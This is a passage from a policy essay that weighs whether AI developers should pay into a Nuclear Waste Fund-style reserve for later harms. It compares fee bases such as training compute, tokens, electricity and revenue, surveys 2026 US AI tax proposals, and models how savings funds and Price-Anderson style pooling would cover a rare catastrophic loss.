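Developers may also have a duty to secure models they never published. A thief who copied a powerful model's weights could run it without the developer's safeguards. Kierans and colleagues note that nuclear operators remain liable for harm that third parties cause if the operator's security was inadequate, and they argue that AI companies should have a similar responsibility. Under such a rule, a developer that kept an old model would have to guard it for as long as it was dangerous, even if the model earned nothing.

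Protecting the weights of retired models is a closer parallel to a closed nuclear plant, though the weights take up little room. A model with five trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fills ten terabytes, or about one large hard drive. The expense is in guards, restricted computers and vetted staff. If each retired model cost as much to protect as one of the Yankee companies' fuel sites, nearly $10 million a year, ten of them would cost about $100 million a year. That is a small sum for a company that trains frontier models, though a large one for a charity. This estimate is probably too high, because one secure facility could hold many models.

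Unlike the owner of spent fuel, a developer can also end the duty at any time by deleting the files. But researchers may want to study some models, and a court may need to examine one that allegedly caused an injury, perhaps years later if the time limit for suing runs from the day the victim discovered the harm. These are reasons for a rule on how long to keep a model and who pays, and a modest charge at the time of training could cover the cost.

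The cost of guarding a retired model therefore meets most of the criteria. It will arise whenever somebody keeps a dangerous model, and security staff can estimate it. If the developer failed, a national laboratory could take the files and destroy them once nobody needed them. But the cost does not grow with use, because a heavily used model needs no more guarding in retirement than an unused one.

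### Replacing cryptography after an AI discovery

A larger kind of cost became visible in December 2026. In a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026) on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each company had discovered flaws in some of the cryptography on which the internet relies. Their researchers made the discoveries independently, during tests of unreleased models. According to the companies, the flaws are mathematical, have "always existed" and pose no immediate threat to the public. They told the US government before the announcement and are withholding the methods.

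Three days earlier, the National Security Agency had called for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics that a quantum computer should not be able to break. It warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted messages and that some equipment on sale today might be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*). Eight technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the government in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI also brought their own switch forward by several years, to the first half of 2027.

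Nobody outside a small group can yet estimate what the discovery will cost. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat to the public’* that, as of 6 December, neither the companies nor the government had named the affected standards or explained whether the flaws weaken or break them. The cost depends heavily on which it is, because users can replace a weakened standard as they renew equipment but must replace a broken one at once.

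*Report on Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2024), from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), estimates that moving the federal government's priority systems to post-quantum cryptography will cost about $7.1 billion in 2024 dollars from 2025 to 2035. Agencies listed where their systems used vulnerable cryptography and estimated the cost of replacing it, and the Office of the National Cyber Director used their figures to project a government-wide total. OMB called the agencies' initial estimates a rough order of magnitude. The total excludes national security systems, state governments and private companies, so the full cost of the change will be much higher.

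Agencies made those estimates to prepare for quantum computers, not because of AI. The government had also begun to speed up the migration before the December announcement. In June, Vought (2026), in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, ordered agencies to migrate faster under a new executive order. The trade publication MeriTalk reported that agencies had 120 days to submit plans and until the end of 2030 to remove as much of the risk as feasible, with later phases running to 2035.

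AI is therefore responsible for at most the extra cost of doing the work sooner. If the discovery made agencies spend the whole $7.1 billion three years earlier than planned, and the government borrowed at 4 percent, the extra interest would be about $0.9 billion. Rushed contracts and equipment scrapped early would add to that. Charging developers the full $7.1 billion would make them pay for a problem that mathematicians and quantum engineers had created decades earlier.

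It is debatable whether the companies should pay even the $0.9 billion. They did not create the weaknesses, and an adversary might have found them first. The companies cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If the government billed whichever company reported a flaw, companies would have a reason to keep quiet or stop looking. A fee on every developer's computing would avoid this, since a developer would owe the same whether or not it reported a flaw. The best argument for such a fee is that AI is helping people find old flaws faster, which leaves defenders less time to fix each one. Hospitals and small towns have to replace their systems on a timetable set partly by AI companies' progress, and nobody has put money aside for them.

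Some of the damage may be irreversible. OMB describes how attackers can copy encrypted messages today and store them until they can be decrypted. Replacing the cryptography protects new messages but not copies already taken. Storage is expensive and attackers do not know which messages are worth storing, which limits the loss but also makes it almost impossible to estimate.

The discovery of December 2026 will create a cost that officials may be able to estimate once they name the standards. The cost does not grow with token sales, because the weaknesses were found in tests on models that no customer had used. The government can replace its own systems and help others pay for theirs. Under the FASAB rules, however, most of this is planned spending and not yet a debt, because an agency generally owes a supplier only after the equipment arrives. Anthropic has separately published work on the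 mathematics behind two of the new post-quantum algorithms. According to Johnson, the work suggests that the foundations of that mathematics may be weaker than expected, though not enough to stop using the algorithms. If AI ever broke one of the replacements, organisations would have to migrate again, and nobody can estimate when that would happen or what it would cost.

### Lost jobs

Most of the AI tax bills introduced in 2026 respond to job losses. Some people will certainly lose work to AI, and governments know how to help them, because they already pay unemployment benefits and run training programmes. Job losses also depend more on how much AI is used than a catastrophe does, since an employer that replaces ten clerks with AI will buy more tokens than one that replaces two.

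It is hard to determine what anyone owes. A company may hire fewer people because of AI, or because of high interest rates, falling demand or a decision to move the work abroad. Estimating how many jobs AI has eliminated requires a forecast of how many there would have been without it, which nobody can observe. The courts also had to use a hypothetical to calculate nuclear waste storage damages, but they had a queue and an official schedule to work from. Tokens also help some workers keep their jobs. A lawyer who uses AI to handle more clients could have the same AI bill as a law firm that uses it to employ fewer lawyers.

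A deeper objection to counting lost wages as a deferred liability is that new technology often takes business from some people and gives it to others, and the law does not usually make the winners compensate the losers. The makers of the first spreadsheet programs owed nothing to bookkeepers. Part of what workers lose also goes to customers through lower prices, so charging developers for every lost wage would overstate the loss to society. The time workers spend looking for new jobs and the skills that are no longer in demand are real losses, but unemployment funds already cover some of them. Employers in the United States pay into state funds, generally at higher rates if they have laid off more people, so the charge falls on the companies that decided on the layoffs.

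None of this means that workers should bear the loss alone. A society that gains a great deal from AI can afford to share the gains, and a tax on AI might be a sensible way to do it. But this is a fairness argument that would hold even if AI companies had caused no damage. Such a tax needs neither a forecast of a particular future debt nor a reserved fund to be worthwhile.

### Closer to waste or to accidents

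Congress deals with nuclear accidents separately from nuclear waste, through the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. According to Kierans and colleagues, the act caps the industry's liability at the most insurance the industry can obtain. They call nuclear energy the closest parallel to frontier AI among the industries they studied, but they are thinking of a reactor meltdown rather than spent fuel.

| Possible liability | Will it arise? | Can anyone estimate it? | Does it grow with use? | Can a public body discharge it? | Closer to |
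|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spent nuclear fuel, for comparison | Yes | The quantity well, the price poorly | Yes | Yes, but the US has not | |
| Catastrophe beyond a developer's assets | Unknown | No | Little; it follows ability | It can only compensate | Accidents |
| Harm from abandoned or public models | Small harms yes, large ones unknown | Small harms, in time | Yes, but nobody meters it | It can compensate, not recall | Accidents |
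| Guarding retired models | Yes, until deletion | Yes | No | Yes | Spent fuel |
| Replacing cryptography | Yes for known flaws | Partly | No | For its own systems | Spent fuel once known, accidents before |
| Lost jobs | Yes, in unknown numbers | Poorly | Loosely | It can pay benefits | Neither |

The first premise holds best for costs that hardly need a nuclear-style fund. A developer can pay for guards out of its income, and the government had already planned to replace its cryptography. Nobody can predict the timing or size of the costs that would overwhelm a company. Tran also doubts that taxpayers should back private technological risk when the public benefit is unclear, which was less of a problem for vaccines or electricity.

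No developer could pay for an AI catastrophe, which is a good reason to require insurance, shared liability or a reserve of some size. It is a weaker reason to copy the Nuclear Waste Fund's method, in which a small charge on each unit of output is supposed to add up to a known bill by a known date.

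## What to charge: training compute, tokens or revenue

A small charge on each unit of output can add up to a known bill only if the number of units rises and falls with the cost. The kilowatt-hour came close to meeting this condition, which was the second premise of the case for copying the Nuclear Waste Fund. It was also convenient because a meter at the plant counted it, the plant could not move abroad, and a nuclear kilowatt-hour took about as much fission in 2014 as in 1983.

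*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists options ranging from a fee on data centres' water to a levy on robotaxis. Five bases could plausibly support a fund for later harms: the operations that train a model, the hours its chips run, the electricity they use, the tokens the model processes and the money it earns. Training operations are the best guide to what a model can do, and revenue is the best guide to what its developer can pay, but none of the five is a good guide to harm.

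### Training operations

A charge on training would be a price per arithmetic operation. At an illustrative rate of one dollar per 10¹⁸ operations, a model trained with 10²⁶ operations would owe $100 million. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) argue in *Position* for taxing tokens instead, but they accept that operations may be easier to audit. Cloud companies already record how much computing power each customer uses and whether the customer is training a model or running one. A developer that owns its data centres would have to count its own operations, and an inspector would need the developer's logs to check the figure.

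More training generally produces a more capable model, so training compute is probably a better measure of catastrophic risk than tokens or revenue. It is still a rough measure, because it doesn't reflect the precautions a developer takes. A developer that removes virology papers from its training data and teaches its model to refuse dangerous requests would owe $100 million for 10²⁶ operations, the same as a developer that does neither.

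Better training methods further weaken the link between the fee and the danger. If researchers halve the operations needed to reach a given ability, the next model of that ability owes $50 million, though it is just as dangerous. After five halvings it owes about $3 million. Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), which proposes a levy in company shares, covers companies that develop or sell models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. It would require the Treasury to adjust that threshold every year as training becomes more efficient. Congress could index a fee per operation in the same way. Officials would then have to estimate each year how much training methods had improved, and developers could dispute the estimate, as nuclear plant owners disputed the Secretary of Energy's yearly finding on the nuclear waste fee.

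Developers could also avoid the fee through distillation, which means training a small model on a large model's answers. The small model gains much of the large one's ability with a fraction of the operations. A company abroad could distil an American model and owe nothing. Developers can also improve a finished model's answers by using more computing on each request, which a charge on training would not cover.

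The tax economists Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, object that a compute tax discourages the training that makes models better and that its base shrinks as training becomes more efficient. The base has not shrunk so far. US data centre construction has quadrupled in four years, according to the Senate Finance Committee Democratic staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026). This growth suggests that developers have used their efficiency gains to train and run more.

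Gordon and Patel also see a conflict in any tax that singles out AI, because a tax that sharply reduces AI use raises little money. This is a strong objection to a tax that has to pay for general spending, but it matters less for a fund that covers a particular harm, because a fee that reduces the harmful activity also reduces what the fund will need. When a reactor closed, it stopped producing waste as well as paying the fee. But revenue and need fall together only if the fee is charged on a unit that tracks the harm. Under a fee on training compute, a developer that found a way to train with fewer operations would pay less without making its model safer.

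### Chip-hours

A fee on the time that AI chips run would apply to both training and inference. Cloud companies rent chips by the hour, so invoices already record this time for much of the industry. But chips keep getting faster, and a developer that switched to chips three times as fast would owe a third as much for the same training run. Organizations with older chips, such as universities and start-ups, would therefore pay the most for the same amount of computing.

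Officials would have to decide which chips count, since a good gaming card can run a small model. They would also have to find those chips. A US developer can rent chips in another country, and a company can run models in its own building without telling anyone. Irwin and colleagues cite earlier proposals for an international registry of advanced chips and for secure hardware that could report how it is being used. Both are still research projects.

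In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, the economist Brian Albrecht calls a tax on chip-hours, processing power or data centre electricity about as bad as a tax can be by the usual benchmarks. The standard reasoning is that taxing a tool pushes businesses towards worse ways of making the same goods, so the economy produces less. Economists make an exception where using the tool harms other people and its price doesn't reflect that harm, as with pollution. Supporters of a chip-hour fee can appeal to that exception, but they would need to show that an extra hour causes roughly predictable damage, even though the same hour could be used to train a model for designing weapons, to train one for sorting post, or for something other than training AI.

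### Electricity

Electricity use is the fee base closest to the Nuclear Waste Fund's, and one state has already adopted it. In late June Virginia, the world's largest hub for data centres, approved a temporary surtax of 1.1 cents on each kilowatt-hour they use, according to TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites the Tax Bargain for AI Data Centers* (2026). The surtax is eleven times the old nuclear fee and lasts two years. It can raise at most $600 million a year, which it would reach at about 55 billion kilowatt-hours. Data centres cannot avoid it by generating their own power, which is also taxed. Virginia kept its sales tax exemption for data centre equipment, which costs the state roughly three times as much as the surtax can raise.

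Representative Andrea Salinas of Oregon proposed a federal version in August. Her bill, H.R. 10102, would charge one cent per kilowatt-hour at data centres with more than one megawatt of capacity. She expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year (Leddy, *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*), which implies charging for about 176 billion kilowatt-hours. The money could pay for public land protection, affordable housing, hazardous waste cleanup and infrastructure.

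Electricity use can be metered reliably, and it tracks some costs. A data centre's demand can raise its neighbours' power prices, and generating the electricity uses water and may pollute the air. These costs arise as the electricity is used, though, so a government can charge for them and spend the money at once. Electricity use is not a measure of misuse. It also includes film streaming and photo storage, which large data centres often handle alongside AI.

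A one-gigawatt AI campus running all year would use 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours and owe about $88 million at Salinas's rate of one cent per kilowatt-hour, a small sum for a site that costs tens of billions of dollars to build. If its next chips did twice as many operations per kilowatt-hour, the charge on each operation would halve. An operator could also avoid the charge by building abroad. The Cato Institute's Scott Lincicome, whom Leddy quotes, warns that blocking data centres in the United States would send the business overseas, along with jobs and tax revenue. A one-cent charge is much less severe than a block, and companies choose sites for reliable power and fast connections as well as for price.

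### Tokens

Developers already count tokens because they bill their largest customers by the token. An op-ed in The American Prospect, which Representative Greg Casar's office republished, argues that this makes a levy on tokens practical.

A token is a less stable unit than a kilowatt-hour. Each developer's software divides text in its own way, and the same sentence can take more tokens in one language than in another. Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* notes that writing text takes fewer tokens than producing code, images or video. If a developer changed its software so that each token held twice as much text, a fixed charge per token would raise half as much from the same answers.

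Several politicians have proposed a token tax without giving a rate. Bloomberg Government reported that Tom Steyer, as a candidate for governor of California, suggested "a fraction of a cent" for each unit of data to pay for a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund). The AI Daily Brief reported that Mallory McMorrow, as a Senate candidate in Michigan, used similar terms for a worker protection plan. That wording allows a very wide range of rates, including some far above what developers charge for tokens. A tenth of a cent per token, the same amount as the nuclear fee per kilowatt-hour, would be $1,000 per million tokens.

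In May, the investor Mark Cuban proposed charging commercial AI providers less than 50 cents per million tokens, which he expected to raise about $10 billion a year at first, as Digital Today reported. At 50 cents, raising that much would require 20 quadrillion tokens a year, or about 59 million for every person in the United States, and a lower rate would require more. The money could reduce the federal debt or support workers who lose jobs to AI. Cuban would exempt open-source models and models that run on people's own devices.

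A fee of 50 cents per million tokens would raise $500,000 from a trillion tokens of homework help and translation, but nothing from a criminal who used a small open model at home to write malware that shut down a hospital. The nuclear fee could not have this problem, because a kilowatt-hour left the same waste whoever used it.

### What falling prices do to a token fee

The price of an answer of a given quality has fallen steeply since 2023, as developers found cheaper ways to run their models and competed for customers. When prices fall, a fixed charge per token becomes a larger share of the price, while a percentage charge raises less money per token. The table compares Cuban's upper limit with a 2 percent charge.

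| Price of a million tokens | A 50-cent charge as a share of the price | A 2 percent charge |
|---|---|---|
| $25 | 2% | 50 cents |
| $5 | 10% | 10 cents |
| $1 | 50% | 2 cents |
| $0.25 | 200% | half a cent |

Suppose customers buy 20 quadrillion tokens at $5 per million, for sales of $100 billion. The fixed charge of $0.50 per million tokens raises $10 billion, and the 2% charge on sales raises $2 billion. If the price then falls to $1 and use triples, sales drop to $60 billion and the percentage charge raises only $1.2 billion. The fixed charge would raise $30 billion if customers kept buying, but they probably would not, because it would add 50% to the price. Congress would have to keep cutting the fixed charge as prices fell, whereas the nuclear fee needed to be raised and never was.

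The Tax Foundation, a research group that generally favours lower taxes, compares these ideas in *Should We Tax Artificial Intelligence?* with the early internet's "bit tax", a proposed charge on each unit of data sent. If a government had fixed the tax at one cent per megabyte, streaming a three-gigabyte film today would cost $30 in tax.

### The case for token taxes

Irwin and colleagues at Oxford want researchers to study token taxes as a response to lost jobs, shrinking tax revenue and growing inequality between countries. The government would charge a percentage of what the developer bills for tokens, exempt small companies and raise the rate gradually. They think such a tax has two advantages over most alternatives. Governments could enforce it through the cloud companies that run the models, and the country where the customer lives would collect it, so poorer countries without AI companies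 would also receive money.

Enforcement would have three stages. The cloud company would first check the developer's token count without seeing how the model works. If that failed, officials would charge a standard amount based on average use of that type of model, an idea taken from Norway's oil taxes. If that failed too, auditors would get access to the model itself. A developer could cheat by dividing the same text into a different number of tokens, secretly substituting a cheaper model or hiding the tokens a model uses while working out its answer. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has yet solved the first two stages, so for now an audit would need the intrusive third one.

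The paper compares seven taxes and rates the token tax as the only one that follows use, is easy to audit and poses little risk to innovation. These ratings are judgements with no measurements behind them, and "high" auditability is generous because the first two audit methods for the token tax do not work yet.

Their argument against charging for operations has a gap, because their own token tax can also fall when a developer becomes more efficient. They imagine a developer that halves the operations needed to produce the same 1,000 tokens of website code. The code replaces as much paid work as before, but a charge on operations falls by half, while they expect the token tax to stay the same. That would be true of a fixed charge per token, but their tax is a percentage of the bill, so it falls too if the developer passes its savings on to customers.

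They would tax only larger firms, and only once AI profits become very large, to limit the risk that high taxes can drive inventive companies abroad. They use the same threshold to answer the argument that cheap AI will spread through the economy and benefit everyone if governments leave its price alone. A profit threshold suits a tax meant to share gains better than it suits a reserve for harm, because a developer could cause a serious accident years before it made a large profit.

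The United States could also retaliate against countries that tax its AI companies, as it threatened to do over European taxes on digital services. Irwin and colleagues suggest that groups of countries act together, as the European Union did with its privacy law. Their answer is weakest for companies that run open models on their own computers, where no cloud company can count the tokens. For these cases, they recommend research on monitoring the chips themselves. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the defence company Anduril, predicted in his reply to Cuban that the government would build a system to track all AI use and punish people who failed to report theirs. That worry becomes more justified as a token tax covers more private computers.

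### Revenue

Companies already report their revenue to auditors and tax authorities, and a fee set as a percentage of revenue adjusts automatically when prices or methods change. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has suggested a 3 percent levy on revenue from model use. *AI Tax Coming?* (Kumaresan, 2026) reports that in March Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii was preparing a progressive revenue tax that AI companies could not deduct from their other taxes.

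The difficulty with a fee on revenue is deciding which revenue comes from AI. A company can add AI to a search engine, charge nothing for it and earn its money from advertising. It can also sell computing power to its own subsidiary at a price it chooses.

H.R. 10044, the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, which Casar introduced with two other House Democrats on 6 August, deals with this by using two bases. According to the bill tracker PRIA's summary, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, companies would owe the higher of 2 percent of the market value of the tokens they process and 3 percent of their AI revenue, including some sales to affiliates. In an ordinary sale the tokens are worth what the customer pays, so the 3 percent applies. The 2 percent applies instead when the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the revenue. A search company that processed $10 billion worth of tokens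 but recorded $2 billion in AI revenue would owe $200 million on its tokens rather than $60 million on its revenue.

Both rates would rise with unemployment once the U-4 rate, which also counts people who have given up looking for work, exceeded 5 percent. They would rise in any recession, even one unrelated to AI, although the Treasury could suspend the tax in an extraordinary national emergency. According to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), a company that deploys an open-weight model would owe the tax if it used the model to reduce workforce costs. Employers would rarely admit to that purpose, so tax officials would have to prove it.

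Senator Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, would tax data centre operators instead. His staff's August paper proposed a tax of a low single-digit percentage of their US gross receipts. The tax would exempt small local operators unless they sell to one of the largest companies, and most others would get a reduction in proportion to their equipment that predates 2024. It would cover data centres in space that serve US customers, but the paper leaves open how to treat data centres in other countries.

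To stop large companies from hiding income inside the group, Wyden's staff would set minimum receipts for each data centre, equal to its costs plus a normal profit, and tax either that minimum or the recorded receipts, whichever was higher. For example, if a site costs $400 million a year to run, including a share of its buildings and equipment, and the assumed profit is 15 percent, the minimum is $460 million. If the owner recorded only $100 million in sales to its own AI division, a 3 percent tax would take $13.8 million instead of $3 million. The rule would apply to operators with more than about $25 billion of data centre assets, and to sites that mainly serve a customer spending at least $2 billion a year on data centre services.

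In *Wyden's AI Tax Could Push Data Center Tax Rates Above 100 Percent* (2026), Adam Michel of the Cato Institute argues that any tax on revenue falls hardest on the companies least able to pay. In his example, a data centre has $220 million in revenue and a 15 percent profit margin, so a 3 percent levy takes $6.6 million, or a fifth of its $33 million profit. The share is the tax rate divided by the margin, so at a 10 percent margin it would be 30 percent. In Santa Clara County, California, where other taxes already take an estimated 80 percent of profit, the levy would leave the data centre with a 15 percent margin no profit after tax.

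Michel's figures assume that the operator cannot raise its prices. But its US competitors would owe the same tax, and a price increase of about 3 percent would cover it. A tax on profit would collect nothing from the developers that matter most here. Ramzanali points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and pay no federal corporate income tax. Yet a company can cause harm in a year when it loses money. Nuclear plants likewise owed their fee in loss-making years, because the fuel they burned still needed a repository.

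Revenue is the best base for a fund that only needs cash. But it is no better a measure of harm than tokens are, and a developer that charged higher prices to pay for more spending on safety would owe more than a careless rival with the same number of customers.

| Fee base | Who counts it | What it tracks best | Main ways round it | Who pays first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training operations | Cloud company or developer | What a model can do, roughly | Better methods, distillation, training abroad | Developer |
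| Chip-hours | Cloud company or chip owner | Computing time | Faster chips, chips abroad | Cloud company or developer |
| Electricity | Power meter | Strain on the grid, water and air | Efficient chips, sites abroad | Data centre operator |
| Tokens | Developer's billing system | Amount of use | Longer tokens, open models on private computers | Developer |
| Revenue | Company accounts | Ability to pay | Free AI in other products, sales to affiliates | Developer or data centre operator |

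### A levy in shares

Sanders's bill, S. 4825, would require AI companies to give the government shares instead of money. A company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI services, data centres, computing equipment or advanced robotics would issue new shares to the government until it held half of the company. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, halving existing shareholders' stake. Companies with other businesses would have to separate their AI operations first. A seven-member commission would vote the government's shares and appoint directors.

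Supporters put the fund's value at $7 trillion, according to The Online Citizen's *Sanders introduces bill for 50% tax on largest AI firms* (2026). Congress could spend 5 percent of that each year on payments to residents and on services such as health care and housing. That is $350 billion, or about $1,000 per person, which matches Sanders's own estimate. But the fund could not sell its shares, and Sanders expects the money to come from dividends, as CPA Practice Advisor's *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders* reports. Because the government would own half of each company, the companies would have to pay all shareholders $700 billion a year in dividends for the fund to receive $350 billion, and several of the best-known companies make no profit.

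This levy avoids some counting problems because nobody has to measure tokens or define AI revenue after the first year. It is unrelated to how much harm a company causes. The bill also forbids using the fund to rescue an insolvent AI company.

### Where the money would go

| Proposal | Charge | Expected income a year | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia's surtax, in force | 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour | Up to $600 million | State budget |
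| Salinas, H.R. 10102 | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | $1.76 billion | Land, housing, clean-up, infrastructure |
| Cuban | Under 50 cents per million tokens | About $10 billion | Federal debt or displaced workers |
| Weinberg | 10% of token charges | No figure | Displaced workers, in a reserved account |
| Casar, H.R. 10044 | 2% of token value or 3% of revenue, whichever is higher | No figure | Public-interest jobs |
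| Amodei | 3% of revenue from model use | No figure | Redistribution, in a form not settled |
| Wyden | Low single-digit percentage of data centre receipts | No figure | Mainly displaced workers |
| Sanders, S. 4825 | Half of each company's shares | About $350 billion | Payments to residents, public services |

None of these proposals reserves money for people whom an AI system injures or defrauds, or for the survivors of a catastrophe. Casar, Wyden and Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, are responding to lost jobs. Weinberg's plan is closest in form to the Nuclear Waste Fund because it would reserve the money for a stated group of people. He set the rate at 10 percent to roughly match what employers pay in payroll taxes. H.R. 10044 would put all its receipts into a trust fund, but mainly to pay for full-time jobs in areas such as childcare, housing and local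 news, with up to a fifth available for training. At 3 percent, it would raise $3 billion for every $100 billion of AI revenue.

According to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026), Wyden released draft text for his tax on 23 October, along with a bill to extend unemployment insurance and pay "Transition Wages" to people who retrain after losing work to AI. His staff had asked the public in August how to use the revenue, so he proposed the tax before settling its purpose. With the nuclear fee in 1982, Congress decided the purpose before it chose the rate.

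The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy separates three aims for AI taxes: sharing the gains more fairly, addressing AI's specific harms and giving the public a stake in the companies. Gordon and Patel think that taxing income from capital more heavily would serve workers and the federal budget better than a tax on AI alone. They may well be right about sharing the gains, since AI's profits are likely to go mostly to investors, whom the current system taxes lightly. But a general tax on capital does not address AI's specific harms, because it takes the same share from an AI investor and a supermarket investor, whatever damage each company does.

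Some critics would start by withdrawing subsidies. Ramzanali reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. Wyden's package and Senator Mark Warner's separate bill, S. 5054, would stop data centre owners deducting the whole cost of new equipment in the year they buy it. Lincicome would also end subsidies, though he opposes new obstacles to building. The Tax Foundation defends the deduction as neutral treatment of investment, and warns that removing it only in the United States would push construction abroad.

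All the federal bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The Tax Foundation expects new tax proposals in 2027 because Democrats have won back both chambers. There is some Republican interest too. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri called the push to tax AI companies "not bad", according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Artificial Intelligence Becomes Ripe Target for Taxes*.

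### Who pays in the end

The company that sends money to the Treasury may recover it from somebody else. How much it recovers depends on how strongly buyers and sellers react to price. For a small tax, the standard formula is:

buyers' share = sellers' response ÷ (sellers' response + buyers' response)

If a 1 percent price rise would lead buyers to cut their use by 2 percent and sellers to supply 2 percent more, the two sides split the tax equally. If sellers would instead supply 8 percent more, buyers pay 80 percent of it.

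In the first year or two, sellers' investors would bear most of a fee, because data centres take time to build and sellers cannot adjust capacity much. Developers that already sell at a loss to win customers might absorb the fee for longer. Over a decade, companies can build as much capacity as customers will pay for, or stop building, which shifts most of the cost to users. A training fee would take longer to reach users than a fee on tokens or revenue, because the developer owes it before selling anything.

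If customers can easily switch to a foreign or open model that owes no fee, American developers cannot raise their prices much, so they must either absorb the cost or lose sales. Luckey made this objection to Cuban's plan, calling it a tax on US companies that would make foreign models more attractive. Charging according to where the customer is, as Irwin and colleagues propose, would cover foreign companies that sell to Americans, as a sales tax covers imported shoes, but it would not cover downloaded models.

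Businesses that use AI to make other things would also pass on much of the cost, so Gordon and Patel expect a token tax to raise prices across the economy, including those of legal work, insurance and software. Economists usually advise taxing what households finally buy rather than these business purchases. In Brookings' *Future tax policy*, Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood also stress the distinction between final AI services and productive capital, and Irwin and colleagues follow them by exempting AI that one business sells to another.

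That exemption makes the tax less wasteful but leaves out much of the activity that worries the tax's supporters. An employer that replaced its clerks with AI would pay nothing, while a student who subscribed to a chatbot would pay. H.R. 10044 would charge for the employer's tokens, which would probably raise prices for its customers. Under either version, a hospital that buys a closely monitored AI service could pay more than someone who misuses a free model on a private computer.

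## Whether a saved-up fund suits a loss of unknown size and date

The case for copying the Nuclear Waste Fund assumes that a fee can raise enough money before the cost comes due. Nuclear waste disposal allowed years for saving, but an AI catastrophe could happen at any time, so a savings fund can fall far short even if officials set the fee correctly.

### What a fair fee would save

If a fund collects the same sum every year and spends nothing, its balance is:

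balance after T years = F[(1 + r)^T − 1]/r

Here F is the yearly fee income and r is the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation. The formula assumes each year's fee arrives at the end of that year. At 3 percent, fees of $1 a year grow to $11.46 after ten years, of which $1.46 is interest.

In an invented example, frontier AI has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a $1 trillion loss. These figures are not a forecast. The expected loss is $10 billion a year, and Congress sets a levy that raises exactly that. (Mark Cuban expected his token charge to raise about as much at first.) The chance of at least one loss within T years is 1 − 0.99^T.

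| Years of saving | Balance (billions) | Chance that the loss has happened by then | Shortfall if it happens then (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $53 | 4.9% | $947 |
| 10 | $115 | 9.6% | $885 |
| 20 | $269 | 18.2% | $731 |
| 30 | $476 | 26.0% | $524 |
| 47 | $1,004 | 37.6% | none |

The levy is fairly priced because it equals the expected cost, but the fund needs 47 years to reach $1 trillion, and there is more than a one in three chance that the loss happens before then. There is also a 37 percent chance that a century passes without a loss, in which case the fund would hold about $6 trillion from developers and their customers.

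A higher levy would fill the fund sooner, but Congress would need to collect about $87 billion a year to have $1 trillion after ten years. If a loss came in the fifth year, the fund would still be less than half full.

Congress could instead let the fund borrow from the Treasury, as the 1982 Act does for nuclear waste. If the loss came in the tenth year, the fund would borrow $885 billion. Interest at 3 percent would be about $27 billion a year, nearly three times the levy, so the debt would grow until Congress raised the levy. Repaying it over thirty years would take about $45 billion a year from the developers that survived the disaster.

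The difficulty is that the loss is rare and huge. If AI instead caused about 1,000 unrelated injuries a year, each costing $10 million, the expected cost would still be $10 billion a year. But in 19 years out of 20, the number of injuries would fall between about 940 and 1,060. The same levy could pay the claims almost from the start, with a reserve of perhaps a tenth of a year's income for bad years. Insurers depend on this kind of averaging, which requires many separate risks. But there are only a few frontier developers, and a single event could hurt all of them.

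### Charging reactor owners after an accident

The Price-Anderson Act requires reactor owners to buy insurance and to promise further payments if an accident happens anywhere in the country, instead of paying into a savings fund. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes the two layers. Each plant site must carry $500 million of private liability insurance, the most that insurers will sell. If an accident costs the public more than that, every large reactor owes an equal share of the excess, up to about $158 million. With 95 reactors, the second layer can provide up to $15 billion, and a 5 percent surcharge can bring the total for both layers to about $16.3 billion.

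Above that limit, the government has promised only that Congress will consider whether to pay, and the Price-Anderson Act does not specify where the money would come from. The government therefore does not guarantee a third layer of insurance, though people often describe it as providing one.

The arrangement avoids the problem in the table, because the promise is worth the same in its first year as in its fiftieth, and nobody has to guess the yearly chance of a meltdown. Owners also keep their money until somebody needs it. The private layer is cheap, with an average premium for a one-reactor site of about $1.1 million in 2025, or 0.2 percent of the cover, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. One closed reactor, San Onofre Unit 1 in California, still belongs to the pool, whereas each plant stopped owing the waste fee when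 it stopped selling electricity.

The main weakness is speed. To protect owners from sudden bills, the law limits each reactor's payments to $24.7 million a year, so collecting the full $158 million would take more than six years. Someone would have to advance the money to victims in the meantime. No US accident has come close to requiring these payments. The worst, the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, cost insurers about $71 million, well within the private layer. The insurers gave evacuated families cash for living expenses and reimbursed more than 600 people and families for lost wages. Japan's Fukushima disaster of 2011 has cost more than $90 billion in damages to the public, while the Congressional Research Service calculates that the liability limit for a similar US accident at three reactors would be $47.8 billion.

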